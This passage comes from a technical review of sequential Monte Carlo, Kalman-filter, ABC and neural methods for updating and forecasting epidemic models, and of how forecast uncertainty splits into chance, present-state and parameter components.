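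The forecast has two peaks, one near 4 reports and another near 14, which the average does not show. To get the full predictive distribution, the computer simulates many random futures, each starting from a particle drawn according to the weights. With SMC², each simulated future also has its own parameter values, so the forecast includes parameter uncertainty.

Forecasters can calculate other quantities from the same simulations. Steyn and colleagues estimate the probability that New Zealand had eliminated COVID-19 as the share of simulated futures with no new infections in the next 28 days.

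The transition rule matters more for the forecast than for the estimate of the present, because no reports are available to constrain $R_t$ over the forecast period. In Steyn and colleagues' simplest model of the first wave, the logarithm of $R_t$ follows a daily random walk whose steps have an estimated standard deviation of 0.24 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.33). Simulated forward for two weeks from an $R$ of 1, this walk gives a 95% range of about 0.17 to 5.8, which is nearly useless for planning. The steps have to be large because the estimated $R_t$ peaked at 6.8 in mid-March 2020 and then fell far enough to end the wave. That peak is probably too high, since the model does not account separately for the many imported cases.

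### A sudden change in reporting

Sequential methods assume that today's posterior is close to yesterday's, and Birrell and colleagues tested what happens when it is not. They simulated an influenza pandemic like the one in England in 2009, with a first wave that ended in the school holidays and a second in winter. On day 83 of the simulation, a public health intervention changed how cases were reported.

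The researchers' transmission model is deterministic, so the likelihood is exact and the parameter particles don't need their own particle filters. The algorithm otherwise works like SMC², including the moves that rejuvenate the particles after resampling. They compared its posterior with that of a full MCMC fit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

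In the simpler of the two scenarios, the data were confirmed cases and antibody surveys. The version that moved one parameter at a time had a divergence of about 0.9 in the weeks before the intervention and 6.6 by day 120. The divergence was 0.1 at the end of the next period, which began from a new MCMC fit. After day 50, the basic algorithm used about 3,000 to 27,000 likelihood evaluations a day, compared with more than 6 million model evaluations for the full MCMC fit, but its results were wrong for more than a month after the intervention.

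The problem arose with the parameters that the intervention introduced, such as the new reporting fraction. Data from before day 84 gave no information about them, so the particles were scattered across a vague prior. The first days of new data gave almost all the weight to a few particles, and resampling copied those few many times. Moving each copy slightly made the particles distinct again, and the effective sample size went back to nearly its maximum. But the copies were still tightly clustered around a few original particles, which could not be detected from the effective sample size alone.

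Birrell and colleagues made three changes. They introduced each day's data gradually, by raising the likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1, and moved the particles whenever the weights became too uneven. They combined large moves that change all the parameters at once with small moves that change a single parameter. They also kept moving the particles until copies of the same parent predicted total epidemic sizes that were hardly more similar than those predicted by unrelated particles.

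Forty more runs of the MCMC fit provided a baseline for judging the result, since even correct MCMC runs differ a little. The table shows the 95th percentile of their divergences and the divergence of the sequential method under its strictest rule for when to stop moving.

| Day | 95% limit for repeated MCMC | Sequential, data added gradually | Sequential, data added at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
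| 84 | 0.73 | 3.48 | 1.51 |
| 85 | 0.14 | 1.68 | 1.02 |
| 86 | 0.37 | 2.02 | 1.24 |
| 87 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 120 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

For three days, adding the data gradually worked less well than adding them all at once, but from day 87 its results were indistinguishable from those of a full refit. When the data were added all at once, the sequential method never matched the full refit.

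In the harder scenario, most of the information came from visits to doctors for flu-like illness, many of which had other causes. MCMC is a doubtful standard for comparison here, because its chain stayed in one part of the plausible region on days 85 and 86, when the data could barely separate some parameters of the background illness. The particles covered the whole region. Thousands of short chains with different starting points are less likely to all get stuck in one part than a single long chain. The two methods gave almost identical three-week forecasts on day 90, but their forecasts made on day 164 diverged from day 178 onwards, when the model's background rate changed again.

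The sequential method took less time each day as the epidemic went on, while MCMC took more. Part of the speed difference comes from hardware, because the sequential method ran on 255 processors, far more than a single MCMC chain can easily use. Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that a better MCMC algorithm would have narrowed the gap, though it would also have sped up the moves inside the sequential method. Their test was also easier than a real epidemic, because the data came from the same model that they fitted and the algorithm knew the date of the intervention. For unannounced changes, they suggest treating a sudden drop in the effective sample size as a warning that the model no longer fits.

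### Particles that carry infection dates

Farm epidemics raise a different difficulty, because each particle must include a list of which farms are infected. During the 28 days that Welding and Neal analysed in Cumbria, vets reported about 13 newly infected farms a day. If any one of those 13 farms is still healthy in a particle, the new data have zero probability under that particle. If a particle had a 10% chance of including each farm among its hidden infections, only one particle in ten trillion would include all 13 farms reported in a single day.

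Welding and Neal repair the particles instead of discarding them. Suppose vets find an infection on farm J, which is healthy in a given particle. The algorithm picks a farm L that has a hidden infection in that particle, gives L's infection date to J, and makes L healthy. The particle now agrees with the data and has the same number of infections as before. The swap works as long as the particle has at least as many hidden infections as new detections.

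In a population that mixes evenly, a simple formula corrects the weights for the swap. When infection risk depends on location, the formula introduces a small bias, because J may be far from any infected farm while L was next door to one. After each day's swaps and resampling, the algorithm therefore does a short MCMC run for every particle, using the data augmentation moves described earlier. These runs target the correct posterior, so they gradually remove the bias. They can be short because the particles start close to the right distribution, and only the collection as a whole has to represent the posterior.

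In simulated epidemics among 300 and 500 individuals, using 1,000 particles with 25 or 50 MCMC steps each per day gave results that agreed closely with full refits. At 25 steps, five days of updating took 125,000 iterations, compared with 60,000 for one refit every five days. But the particles can run on separate processors, and with five processors the sequential method was faster than refitting.

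For Cumbria, Welding and Neal started from an MCMC fit on day 4, when vets had reported 15 farms, and updated it daily until day 32, when the total was 386. Each daily update used 1,000 particles and up to 500 steps per particle, or at most half a million iterations. That is a third of the number they used for one full refit at this stage.

| Day | Hidden infected farms, sequential | Hidden infected farms, MCMC | Susceptibility of cattle relative to sheep, sequential | Susceptibility of cattle relative to sheep, MCMC |
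| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 86 | 94 | 3.15 | 4.35 |
| 18 | 95 | 105 | 4.69 | 4.97 |
| 25 | 169 | 180 | 5.61 | 5.87 |
| 32 | 128 | 137 | 8.20 | 8.55 |

Welding and Neal describe the agreement as good, and every gap is smaller than the posterior's standard deviation. But the gaps are all in the same direction, because the sequential estimate lagged behind as the estimated susceptibility of cattle rose. With 200 steps a day instead of 500, the day 11 estimate lagged further, at 2.54. Short runs probably cause this lag by leaving the particles partly where the previous day's posterior was. The estimated number of hidden farms was 6–10% too low, which is a small error for a forecast but could lead to too few farm visits.

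In the full refits, the estimated transmission rate fell by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) with every 5.1 km of distance on day 11, and with every 3.4 km on day 32. Welding and Neal suggest that control measures were increasingly stopping long-range spread. Their model has one distance parameter for the whole epidemic, so the day 32 estimate still averages over the weeks before the controls took effect, and the true range by then was probably shorter than 3.4 km. Daily updating does not correct this, because with fixed parameters the recursion weights old and new data equally and at best reproduces the posterior of a full refit. In New Zealand, where the model had the same limitation, a sequential method would have given forecasts about as high as those from the monthly refits.

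## Which approximations make updating faster, and what do they cost?

SMC² slows down as an epidemic goes on because each rejuvenation reruns the particle filters from the first day of data. Researchers have found several ways to reduce or avoid this work, but all of them lose the guarantee that the particles represent the model's exact posterior.

### Using only recent data

Temfack and Wyse rerun the filters over a fixed window of recent days. In the previous section's example, a 20-day window cuts a rejuvenation on day 100 from 25 million one-day simulations to 5 million, and the cost is still 5 million on day 300. The acceptance rule is the one from particle MCMC, except that the likelihood ratio covers only the last $k$ days:

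$$
\frac{p(y_{1:t}\mid\theta^*)}{p(y_{1:t}\mid\theta)}\approx\frac{p(y_{t-k:t}\mid\theta^*)}{p(y_{t-k:t}\mid\theta)}
$$

The windowed rule is accurate if the older data fit the proposed and current values about equally well. Suppose instead that the first 80 days make an incubation period of three days 150 times less probable than one of four days, while the last 20 days fit both equally well. The full rule would almost never let a particle move from four days to three, but the windowed rule would. After several rejuvenations, the particles drift towards the distribution that the window and the prior alone support, which is usually wider than the full posterior.

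Temfack and Wyse justify the window by assuming that the parameters never change, so recent data carry the same kind of information about them as older data. If a parameter changes, the older data and the data in the window support different values, and the particles represent a blend of the two that depends on when the rejuvenations occurred. The transmission rate does not have this problem because it is part of the hidden state and can vary from day to day.

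The windowed method saved a modest amount of time in tests on two simulated 100-day epidemics. With a 20-day window, it ran 1.7 times as fast as full SMC² when transmission was constant and 3.2 times as fast when transmission varied. With an 80-day window, the gains were 2% and 6%, respectively. The window saves no time until the record is longer than the window, and most rejuvenations in the constant-transmission test came early.

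The 20-day window also lost little accuracy. In the constant-transmission test, where the true incubation period was 3 days, full SMC² gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 4.3 days and the window gave 1.5 to 4.4 days. The window's intervals for the transmission and recovery rates were slightly narrower than those of full SMC², so some of these differences are probably random variation between runs.

Temfack and Wyse then fitted 365 days of Irish COVID-19 cases, from February 2020 to February 2021, with an 80-day window, 1,000 parameter particles and 500 state particles. This took less than five hours on a desktop computer, or under a minute per day of data on average. They do not report how long full SMC² would have taken. When they split the year into four periods and started each from the previous period's results, the estimates hardly changed.

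The model's assumption about reporting probably causes more error in the Irish estimates than the window does. The model treats every infection with symptoms as a reported case and estimates that 41% of infections had no symptoms, which implies that surveillance reported about 59% of infections. An antibody survey of people aged 12 to 69 in summer 2020, cited in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, found about three times as many infections as confirmed cases, so only about a third were reported. Exact SMC² would have the same problem because the assumption is part of the model.

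### Shifting the simulations instead of weighting them

The ensemble Kalman filter, which the studies of undocumented COVID-19 in China and of West Nile virus used, never discards a simulation. When new data arrive, it moves each simulated epidemic towards them. If simulation $i$ has a hidden quantity $x^{(i)}$, such as its number of infections, and expects $h^{(i)}$ reports, the update after $y$ reports arrive is

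$$
x^{(i)}_{\text{new}}=x^{(i)}+K\left(y+v^{(i)}-h^{(i)}\right),\qquad K=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+V}
$$

The covariance and variance are taken across the simulations, and $V$ is the variance of the observation noise. The gain $K$ is the slope of a line that predicts $x$ from the number of reports. The random number $v^{(i)}$ has variance $V$, and without it the simulations would end up too close together.

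In the three-particle example from the previous section, the simulations have 5, 10 and 20 infections and 2, 4 and 8 expected reports, and 6 reports arrive. The variance of the expected reports is 9.3, and the average Poisson variance is 4.7. The covariance between infections and expected reports is 23.3, so the gain is $23.3/(9.3+4.7)\approx 1.67$ for infections. It is 0.12 for $R$. Without the random numbers, the update gives the following values.

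| $R$ before | $R$ after | Infections before | Infections after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 5 | 11.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.34 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 1.7 | 1.46 | 20 | 16.7 |

The average number of infections rises to 13.9 and the average $R$ to 1.29, compared with 14.9 and 1.38 in the particle filter. All three simulations remain in use, so a few hundred can be enough where a particle filter might need many thousands.

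Given enough simulations, the update is exact only when the model is linear and everything follows a normal distribution. Infection counts in small outbreaks are far from normally distributed. If no reports had arrived and the random number for the smallest simulation were a fairly typical $-2.2$, the update would give that simulation about $-2$ infections, which the program would have to reset to zero.

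A subtler problem is that the Kalman update can lose the shape of a skewed or two-peaked distribution. The particle filter's forecast for the following week had one peak near 4 reports and another near 14. After the Kalman update, the three simulations have expected counts of 5.0, 7.1 and 9.8 reports. The random numbers would spread them out more, but still around one centre. Early in an outbreak, the infection may either die out or take off, and a forecast centred between those outcomes does not describe either one.

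### A Kalman filter inside SMC²

The ensemble Kalman filter also estimates the likelihood, so it can replace the particle filter inside each parameter particle. The estimate is a normal density with the mean and variance of the predicted reports. In the example, the mean is 4.7 and the variance is 14, so the density at 6 reports is 0.100, compared with the particle filter's average weight of 0.079. Because of errors like this, the method doesn't converge to the exact posterior, however many particles it uses.

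In December 2025, *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* tested the replacement on three simulated epidemics in a population of 500,000, using 1,000 parameter particles with 200 simulations each. Its corrected density formula removes the bias from a limited number of simulations, but not the error from assuming a normal distribution.

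| Simulated epidemic | Time, SMC² | Time, Kalman version | Average error in $R$, SMC² | Average error in $R$, Kalman version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One surge and a mild resurgence | 2,277 s | 467 s | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| One long wave | 3,929 s | 639 s | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Repeated waves | 3,766 s | 543 s | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The Kalman version was five to seven times as fast as full SMC² and about as accurate. The two methods differed most clearly in their estimates of how much the transmission rate varies from day to day. In forecasts that let the rate keep varying, this parameter largely determines how quickly the intervals widen. For the 2022 US mpox outbreak, the Kalman version took 16 minutes of computing time and full SMC² took nearly two and a half hours, with similar estimates.

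These tests favoured the Kalman filter because no simulated outbreak could die out by chance, which is the situation where a normal approximation is at its worst. In the paper's model, only the transmission rate varies at random, while the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people follow deterministic equations. The paper acknowledges that the filter can overstate uncertainty when counts are extremely low and suggests other methods for that case. Each rejuvenation still replays the whole record, so updates slow down as data accumulate.

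### Resampling each age group separately

A particle filter that tracks several groups at once needs simulations that fit all of them. If one simulation in ten fits the latest data well in any given age group, only about one in 10,000 fits all of four age groups. The filter then gives nearly all the weight to a few simulations.

A block particle filter weights and resamples each age group separately, so it can keep the one in ten simulations that fit the under-25s and a different one in ten that fit the over-64s. It then randomly combines the pieces it kept for each group into complete epidemics. The groups still infect each other when the filter simulates the next day.

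Resampling the age groups separately and then recombining them loses some of the correlation between them. In a simulation where a large outbreak among young adults has spread to their parents, both groups have many infections. After separate resampling, those young adults may be paired with an older group from a simulation with few infections. The pairing fits each group's data but may describe an epidemic that the model would rarely produce.

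*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, published in November 2026, used a block filter inside SMC² for four age groups in Ireland from 1 March to 17 July 2022. The run took about 11 hours on 16 processor cores. The standard filter would have been unworkable because its log-likelihood estimates varied too much between runs. Their standard deviation should ideally be a little above 1, but it was about 164,000 with 1,000 particles and 4.3 with 20,000. The block filter's was 0.3 with 1,000 particles.

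The block filter's likelihood estimate is biased. With 20,000 particles, its average log-likelihood was about 19 lower than the standard filter's. The true gap is probably larger, because the standard filter's likelihood estimate is unbiased but noisy, which makes its logarithm too low on average. The gap shifts the posterior if it varies with the parameter values, whereas a constant gap would cancel whenever the algorithm compared two sets of values. The figure of 19 comes from only one set, so it doesn't show whether the gap varies.

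The paper's final parameter estimates also agreed closely with those from a particle MCMC run on the full dataset. But the MCMC run used the same block filter, so the comparison tests the sequential updating and not the effect of separate resampling. Better evidence comes from simulated epidemics, in which the method recovered the known transmission patterns.

The filter still showed signs of strain, with the number of state particles reaching its cap of 1,000 by about day 40 and the share of accepted rejuvenation moves falling from about 60% to 10% by day 70. The data also hardly changed the reporting fractions from their priors because of the identifiability problem, which an exact filter would not remove.

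### Keeping simulations that resemble the data

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) needs only a model that can be simulated. The computer draws parameters from the prior, simulates an epidemic and keeps the parameters if the result is close enough to the real data. The parameters it keeps are draws from

$$
p_\varepsilon(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\;\Pr\left(d\left(S(y^*),S(y)\right)\le\varepsilon\mid\theta\right)
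$$

where $y^*$ is a simulated dataset and $S$ reduces a dataset to a few summary statistics, such as weekly totals. The distance between two sets of summaries is $d$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the largest distance that counts as close enough.

The tolerance is necessary because exact matches are rare. Kypraios (2026), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data*, simulated 10 million epidemics in a population of 1,500, and 183 of them infected exactly 350 people. Accepting any total from 340 to 360 would have produced roughly 3,800 matches. Matching weeks of daily counts would be harder than matching this single number.

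A loose tolerance makes the posterior too wide. Suppose a week's count has a standard deviation of 10 around its expected value, and the tolerance is 30. Accepted simulations can miss the real count by up to 30 in either direction, which adds an error with a standard deviation of about 17. The combined standard deviation is 20, so the interval for the expected count is twice as wide as it should be.

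The tolerance can also bias the result. Early in an outbreak that has averaged five cases a day, a simulation that produces almost no cases is off by only about five a day. If the tolerance is six, the computer keeps that simulation, so the posterior includes transmission rates that are far too low.

Summary statistics can lose information that a smaller tolerance cannot recover. The ABC likelihood approaches the true one as the tolerance shrinks if the summaries are sufficient, meaning that they contain all the data's information about the parameters (*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). If the only summary is the total number infected, for example, the speed of the epidemic stays unknown even at zero tolerance. *Permutations accelerate Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) fitted an SIR model to the epidemic wave of March to July 2020 and got a much flatter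 posterior from national totals than from figures for each department, an administrative district.

Theng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations*, used ABC for the 2007 outbreak of equine influenza in Australia. They chose it partly because MCMC is hard to run in parallel and needs new code whenever the model's structure changes. With ABC, a forecaster can add vaccination by changing only the simulator.

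Their version starts with a loose tolerance and tightens it over eight rounds. Each round after the first draws its parameters from near those accepted in the previous one. For the Sydney region, a simulation could differ from the real daily counts by an average of up to 50 cases in the first round and six in the last. The correlation between real and simulated case totals across grid squares also had to be at least 0.3 in the first round and 0.725 in the last. Doubling the simulated cases everywhere would leave this correlation unchanged, so the daily counts are needed to constrain the outbreak's size.

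Theng and colleagues stopped any run that took longer than two days, including time in the computing queue, and used the last completed round with at least 400 accepted parameter sets. The width of a posterior could therefore depend on how busy the computers were. Each round tightens the tolerance on the same data, so ordinary ABC has to start again when more cases arrive.

### Training a neural network to produce the posterior

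ABC throws away nearly every simulation. Neural posterior estimation uses all of them, to train a network that takes a dataset as input and returns a probability distribution over the parameters. Training adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ to minimise the average of

$$
-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid y)
$$

over simulated pairs of parameters and data, where $q_\phi$ is the distribution that the network returns. The average is lowest when the network gives high probability to the parameters that actually produced each dataset. In principle, a trained network can analyse a new dataset in seconds, with no further simulation.

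Kypraios trained one on five million simulated epidemics in populations of 100 to 2,000, using only the population size and the final number infected. For the outbreak of 350 cases among 1,500 people, a population size it had not been trained on, its posterior was very close to the one from the 183 exact matches. In tests with a population of 100, its average estimates of $R_0$ were within about 2% of the correct ones. This is a very easy case, though, because only one parameter is unknown and the epidemic is already over.

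Bazarova, Jadebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models*, tried a harder problem. They fitted a deterministic COVID-19 model to the number of patients in German intensive care units in 2020, using a neural network and MCMC separately. The errors below are the typical gap between each fitted curve and the real number of patients.

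| Period fitted | Time, MCMC | Time, network | Error, MCMC | Error, network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 days from 24 April | about 1,000 s | 71 s | 32 | 66 |
| 31 days from 1 October | about 1,000 s | 61 s | 14 | 86 |
| 31 days from 10 November | about 1,000 s | 60 s | 18 | 99 |
| 201 days from 24 April | over 19,000 s | 157 s | 23 | 326 |

The network's times include training, but the network ran on a graphics processor and MCMC did not. Bazarova and colleagues describe the two methods' posteriors as consistent, though the network's were generally wider. I find that description hard to reconcile with a network error 14 times MCMC's over 201 days, with 21 parameters to estimate. One possible reason for the larger error is that the network was trained on curves from the deterministic model, which lack the random variation in real patient numbers.

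The network also has to be trained on the full range of epidemics the prior allows. Broad priors for the 201-day fit produced many absurd epidemics, so Bazarova and colleagues narrowed the priors for both methods to avoid training the network on such cases.

Learned posteriors can handle missing data if the training simulations have the same gaps as the real records. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* simulates a complete epidemic, passes it through a model of surveillance, and trains a neural network only on what surveillance would have recorded. But if the real data contain something that no simulation did, such as a two-week testing backlog, the network can return a confident but wrong posterior.

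Neural networks can also fit epidemic models without training on thousands of simulated outbreaks. In *Neural parameter calibration and uncertainty quantification for epidemic forecasting*, Gaskin, Conrad and colleagues (2023) trained a network directly on the observed data to find parameters that reproduce them. They built the posterior from how well each parameter value tried during training fit the data. On a simulated SIR epidemic with two unknown parameters, this took about four minutes, compared with 30 for MCMC, and gave a result closer to the true posterior. The network is trained on one dataset, so it must be retrained when new data arrive.

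### The methods side by side

The running times come from different models, datasets and computers, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it approximates | Where it fails | Reported running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windowed SMC² | Replaces the full record with recent data when moving the parameters | Parameters that change, or that only older data can determine | Under 5 hours for 365 days, on a desktop |
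| Ensemble Kalman filter inside SMC² | Treats predictions and reports as normally distributed | Very small counts, and outbreaks that may either die out or take off | 16 minutes for the US mpox outbreak, compared with nearly 2.5 hours for SMC² |
| Block particle filter inside SMC² | Resamples each group separately | Groups whose epidemics are closely linked | About 11 hours for 139 days, on 16 cores |
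| Approximate Bayesian computation | Accepts near matches on summary statistics | Long or detailed data, loose tolerances and uninformative summaries | Up to two days per run, including queueing |
| Neural posterior estimation | Replaces the posterior with a network's output | Many parameters, and data unlike the training simulations | 157 seconds for 201 days on a graphics processor, compared with over 19,000 for MCMC |

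## How much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from unknown parameters?

A forecast interval combines process noise with parameter uncertainty, so a planner can't tell from its width alone whether better surveillance would narrow it. More data can improve the estimate of the transmission rate, but data collected today can't predict next week's chance events. Many papers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric or intrinsic, and uncertainty from unknown parameters epistemic.

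### Splitting the variance

Let $Y$ be next week's number of new infections. The law of total variance separates the two parts:

$$
\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y\mid\theta]\right)
$$

The process noise, $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)]$, is the variance across random futures with the parameters held fixed, averaged over the posterior. The parameter uncertainty, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid\theta])$, is the variance, over the posterior, of the average future for each set of parameters.

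Suppose 20 people are infectious, each infects a Poisson number of others with mean $R$, and the posterior for $R$ has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2. Given $R$, the number of new infections is Poisson with mean $20R$. A Poisson variance equals its mean, so chance contributes $20\times1.5=30$ to the variance on average. Uncertainty about $R$ contributes the variance of $20R$, which is $20^2\times0.2^2=16$. The total variance is 46, and chance accounts for 65% of it.

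| Infectious people | Variance from chance | Variance from not knowing $R$ | Share due to chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 16 | 65% |
| 500 | 750 | 10,000 | 7% |
| 20, with superspreading | 122 | 16 | 88% |
| 500, with superspreading | 3,040 | 10,000 | 23% |

With 25 times as many infectious people, the chance variance is 25 times as large but the parameter variance is 625 times as large. This is because chance differences between people partly cancel out, whereas an error in $R$ applies to everybody. The two variances are equal at about 37 infectious people. The superspreading rows use a negative binomial distribution with variance $R+2R^2$ instead of a Poisson distribution, so that a few people cause many of the infections.

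The forecast's total variance is the sum of the variance from chance and the variance from unknown parameters, so the two interval widths can't simply be added. With 20 infectious people, the forecast's standard deviation is 6.8. Ignoring chance would reduce it to 4 and make the interval about 40% too narrow. With 500 infectious people, ignoring chance would narrow the interval by only 4%.

### The present state as a third source

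The example assumed that somebody had counted the infectious people. In practice their number is a latent variable, and its uncertainty adds a third part:

$$
\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,\theta)\right]}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{E\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y\mid x,\theta]\mid\theta\right)\right]}_{\text{present state}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y\mid\theta]\right)}_{\text{parameters}}
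$$

If the posterior for the number of infectious people has mean 20 and standard deviation 5, independently of $R$, the three parts are 30, 57 and 16. More than half of the variance now comes from not knowing how many people are infectious today. If the forecast is of reported cases rather than infections, observation noise adds a fourth part.

This division is less clear-cut when the hidden state and the parameters depend on each other. With case counts alone, for instance, knowing the reporting fraction would also give the number of infections, so under the formula above, all of the uncertainty about that number comes from the parameters. Conditioning on the state first would instead attribute all of it to the state. Both calculations are correct, and reporting the two parts together is more informative in such a case.

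### Estimating the parts by simulation

Real models have no simple formulas for these variances, but a nested simulation can estimate them:

1. Draw 500 sets of parameters from the posterior.
2. For each set, draw 20 present states that are consistent with it and the data.
3. From each state, simulate 20 random futures.

The variance among futures simulated from the same state estimates how much of the forecast uncertainty comes from chance. The variance among the average futures of different states, within one parameter set, estimates how much comes from uncertainty about the present state. The variance among the averages for the 500 parameter sets estimates how much comes from the unknown parameters. SMC² already stores several states for each parameter set. Ordinary MCMC output usually has only one state for each parameter draw, so the forecaster would have to generate more states.

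The variance of the averages is slightly too high because each average comes from a limited number of runs. If a forecaster simulated ten futures for each value of $R$ in the 20-person example, the averages would have a variance of $16+30/10=19$. Subtracting the remaining chance variance of 3 gives the correct figure of 16.

The design above needs 200,000 simulations, which is too many for a model that follows millions of individuals. Hickmann, Hyman and Del Valle (2015), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Stochastic Models with Parametric Variability*, propose replacing most of the runs with a surrogate, a statistical model that estimates from a limited number of simulations how the distribution of outcomes changes with the parameters. They tested it on a random SIR model of 10,000 people and four outcomes: the height, date and duration of the peak, and the total number infected. The surrogate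 represents chance and parameter uncertainty separately, so a forecaster can study either one without running more simulations.

The method used by Hickmann and colleagues needs outcomes that cluster around one value, so they excluded outbreaks that died out early by keeping only the simulations in which at least 10% of the population became infected. They started each epidemic with two cases and an $R_0$ of roughly 1.2. About two in three such outbreaks die out early, so the reported uncertainty leaves out what is probably the largest effect of chance. A forecaster would have to estimate the probability of extinction separately.

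### How chance accumulates

Chance events in one generation of infections change how many people can infect others in the next. If generation $n$ has mean $M_n$ and variance $V_n$, and each person infects a Poisson number of others with a known mean $R$, then

$$
M_{n+1}=R\,M_n,\qquad V_{n+1}=R^2\,V_n+R\,M_n
$$

The term $R\,M_n$ is the variance added by chance in the latest generation, and $R^2V_n$ is the variance carried over from earlier generations, multiplied by $R^2$. Starting from exactly 20 people with $R=1.5$, the variance is 30 after one generation, 112.5 after two and about 321 after three. By the third generation, 79% of the variance comes from earlier generations. The variance equals the mean after one generation but is nearly five times the mean after three, even though this example has no superspreaders.

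Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, derive a continuous-time version that also allows for random infectious periods and a changing transmission rate. They split the variance into three parts, which come from the length of the infectious periods, the number and timing of the infections each person causes, and randomness carried over from earlier in the epidemic. In one simulated epidemic with known parameters, the second wave was smaller than the first on average but more uncertain, because randomness from the first wave carried over. For forecasts that start midway through an epidemic, they add a term for unknown infection times, which are part of the hidden-state uncertainty. These times matter because a person infected yesterday has nearly all their infections still to cause, while someone infected two weeks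 ago may have none.

When the method was applied to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, a forecast made on day 60 that included only parameter uncertainty contained the eventual outcome, but including chance made the uncertainty 1.3 times as large. If that ratio applies to the standard deviation, chance accounted for about 40% of the total variance.

Penn and colleagues conclude that forecasts that leave out chance drastically underestimate the risk. A factor of 1.3 seems too small to call drastic, and conditions in Hong Kong favoured a large role for chance. Their 95% interval for the average number of people each case would infect was 0.38 to 0.83, so the outbreak was shrinking. They acknowledge that chance would matter less if this number stayed above 1 for long, but consider that rare because immunity, behaviour and control measures tend to keep it near 1.

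In the 20-person example, if $R$ is unknown but constant for five generations, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the share due to chance falls from 65% after one generation to 18% after five. With a mean of 0.9 and the same relative uncertainty (a standard deviation of 0.12), it falls only from 76% to 44%. In a growing epidemic, an error in $R$ compounds while chance events average out over more and more people.

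Chance has a large effect on forecasts of a growing epidemic that start from very few cases. Penn and colleagues simulated COVID-19 in the UK from 31 January 2020, with $R_0$ between 2 and 4 and no data on deaths. When they included chance, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths by 16 March as it did. They assumed that everyone mixes evenly, which they say overstates the uncertainty, but they also left out social and cultural differences that would increase it.

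The contribution of chance also changes during a single wave. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models*, calculated the probability of every possible state of small SIR and SIS epidemics with fixed parameters. (In an SIS model, people become susceptible again when they recover.) The uncertainty was largest around the peak and vanished at the beginning and very late in the outbreak. This is probably because early chance events shift the date of the wave, so on a given day in the middle some epidemics have taken off, some are just starting and some have died out. In the SIR model, uncertainty about the final size was greatest for $R_0$ near 1 and fell at higher values. Computer memory limited the SIR population to 100 people, and these effects would be smaller in a city.

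### Switching off one source at a time

Zaplotnik, Gavrić and Medic (2020), in *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia*, measured the sources differently. Their model has a node for each of Slovenia's roughly two million inhabitants, grouped into households and care homes. In normal conditions, people average 13.5 contacts a day outside the household, but some have far more. Each of 1,000 simulations used a new random network, a new set of initially infected people, and new values for how easily the virus spreads and how the disease progresses. The researchers then repeated the simulations with one source of variation fixed at a time and measured how much the results still differed.

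| What they held fixed | Uncontrolled epidemic | Controlled epidemic with few infected people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission parameters | Largest reduction in spread | Smaller effect |
| Disease progression parameters | Significant reduction | Second-largest reduction |
| Social network and initial cases | Reduction only until about day 10 | Largest reduction, especially early on |

As in the 20- and 500-person examples, when few people are infected the outcome depends on who they are and whom they meet, but as infections grow the virus's transmissibility becomes the main unknown.

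The experiments don't isolate chance, however, because none of them fixed the random draws that decide whether a particular contact passes on the virus. The simulations also treat some missing information as chance. Slovenia's social network is only partly random, since people have actual households, jobs and friends, but the model draws these at random because nobody has recorded them. Zaplotnik and colleagues therefore recommend a more realistic network as the best way to improve forecasts in a controlled epidemic.

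### How past chance affects the estimate of R

Chance also affects the parameter estimates, because forecasters make them from a single epidemic whose course was partly determined by chance. Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2016), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, measured this effect by simulating an Ebola-like disease 10,000 times with the same parameters. Under those parameters, cases were expected to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 21 days. They kept the 58% of outbreaks that reached 50 cases and measured each one's growth over the next 42 days. In the middle 95% of these outbreaks, the estimated time to grow by that factor ranged from 17 to 30 days, even though every simulated case was reported.

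They then reversed the calculation to find which true growth rates could plausibly have produced one observed outbreak. For an observed growth time of 20 days, the estimate of $R_0$ was 2.10, with an interval of 1.80 to 2.45. That interval reflects chance alone, because they treated the incubation period, infectious period and share of transmission from dead bodies as known.

For the real epidemic in West Africa, Taylor and colleagues used data up to 7 September 2014 and let the share of transmission from dead bodies range from 10% to 40%. They compared their results with one of the first published analyses.

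| Country | $R_0$ in the early analysis | $R_0$ with chance and uncertain timing of transmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guinea | 1.51 (1.50–1.52) | 1.24 (1.04–1.42) |
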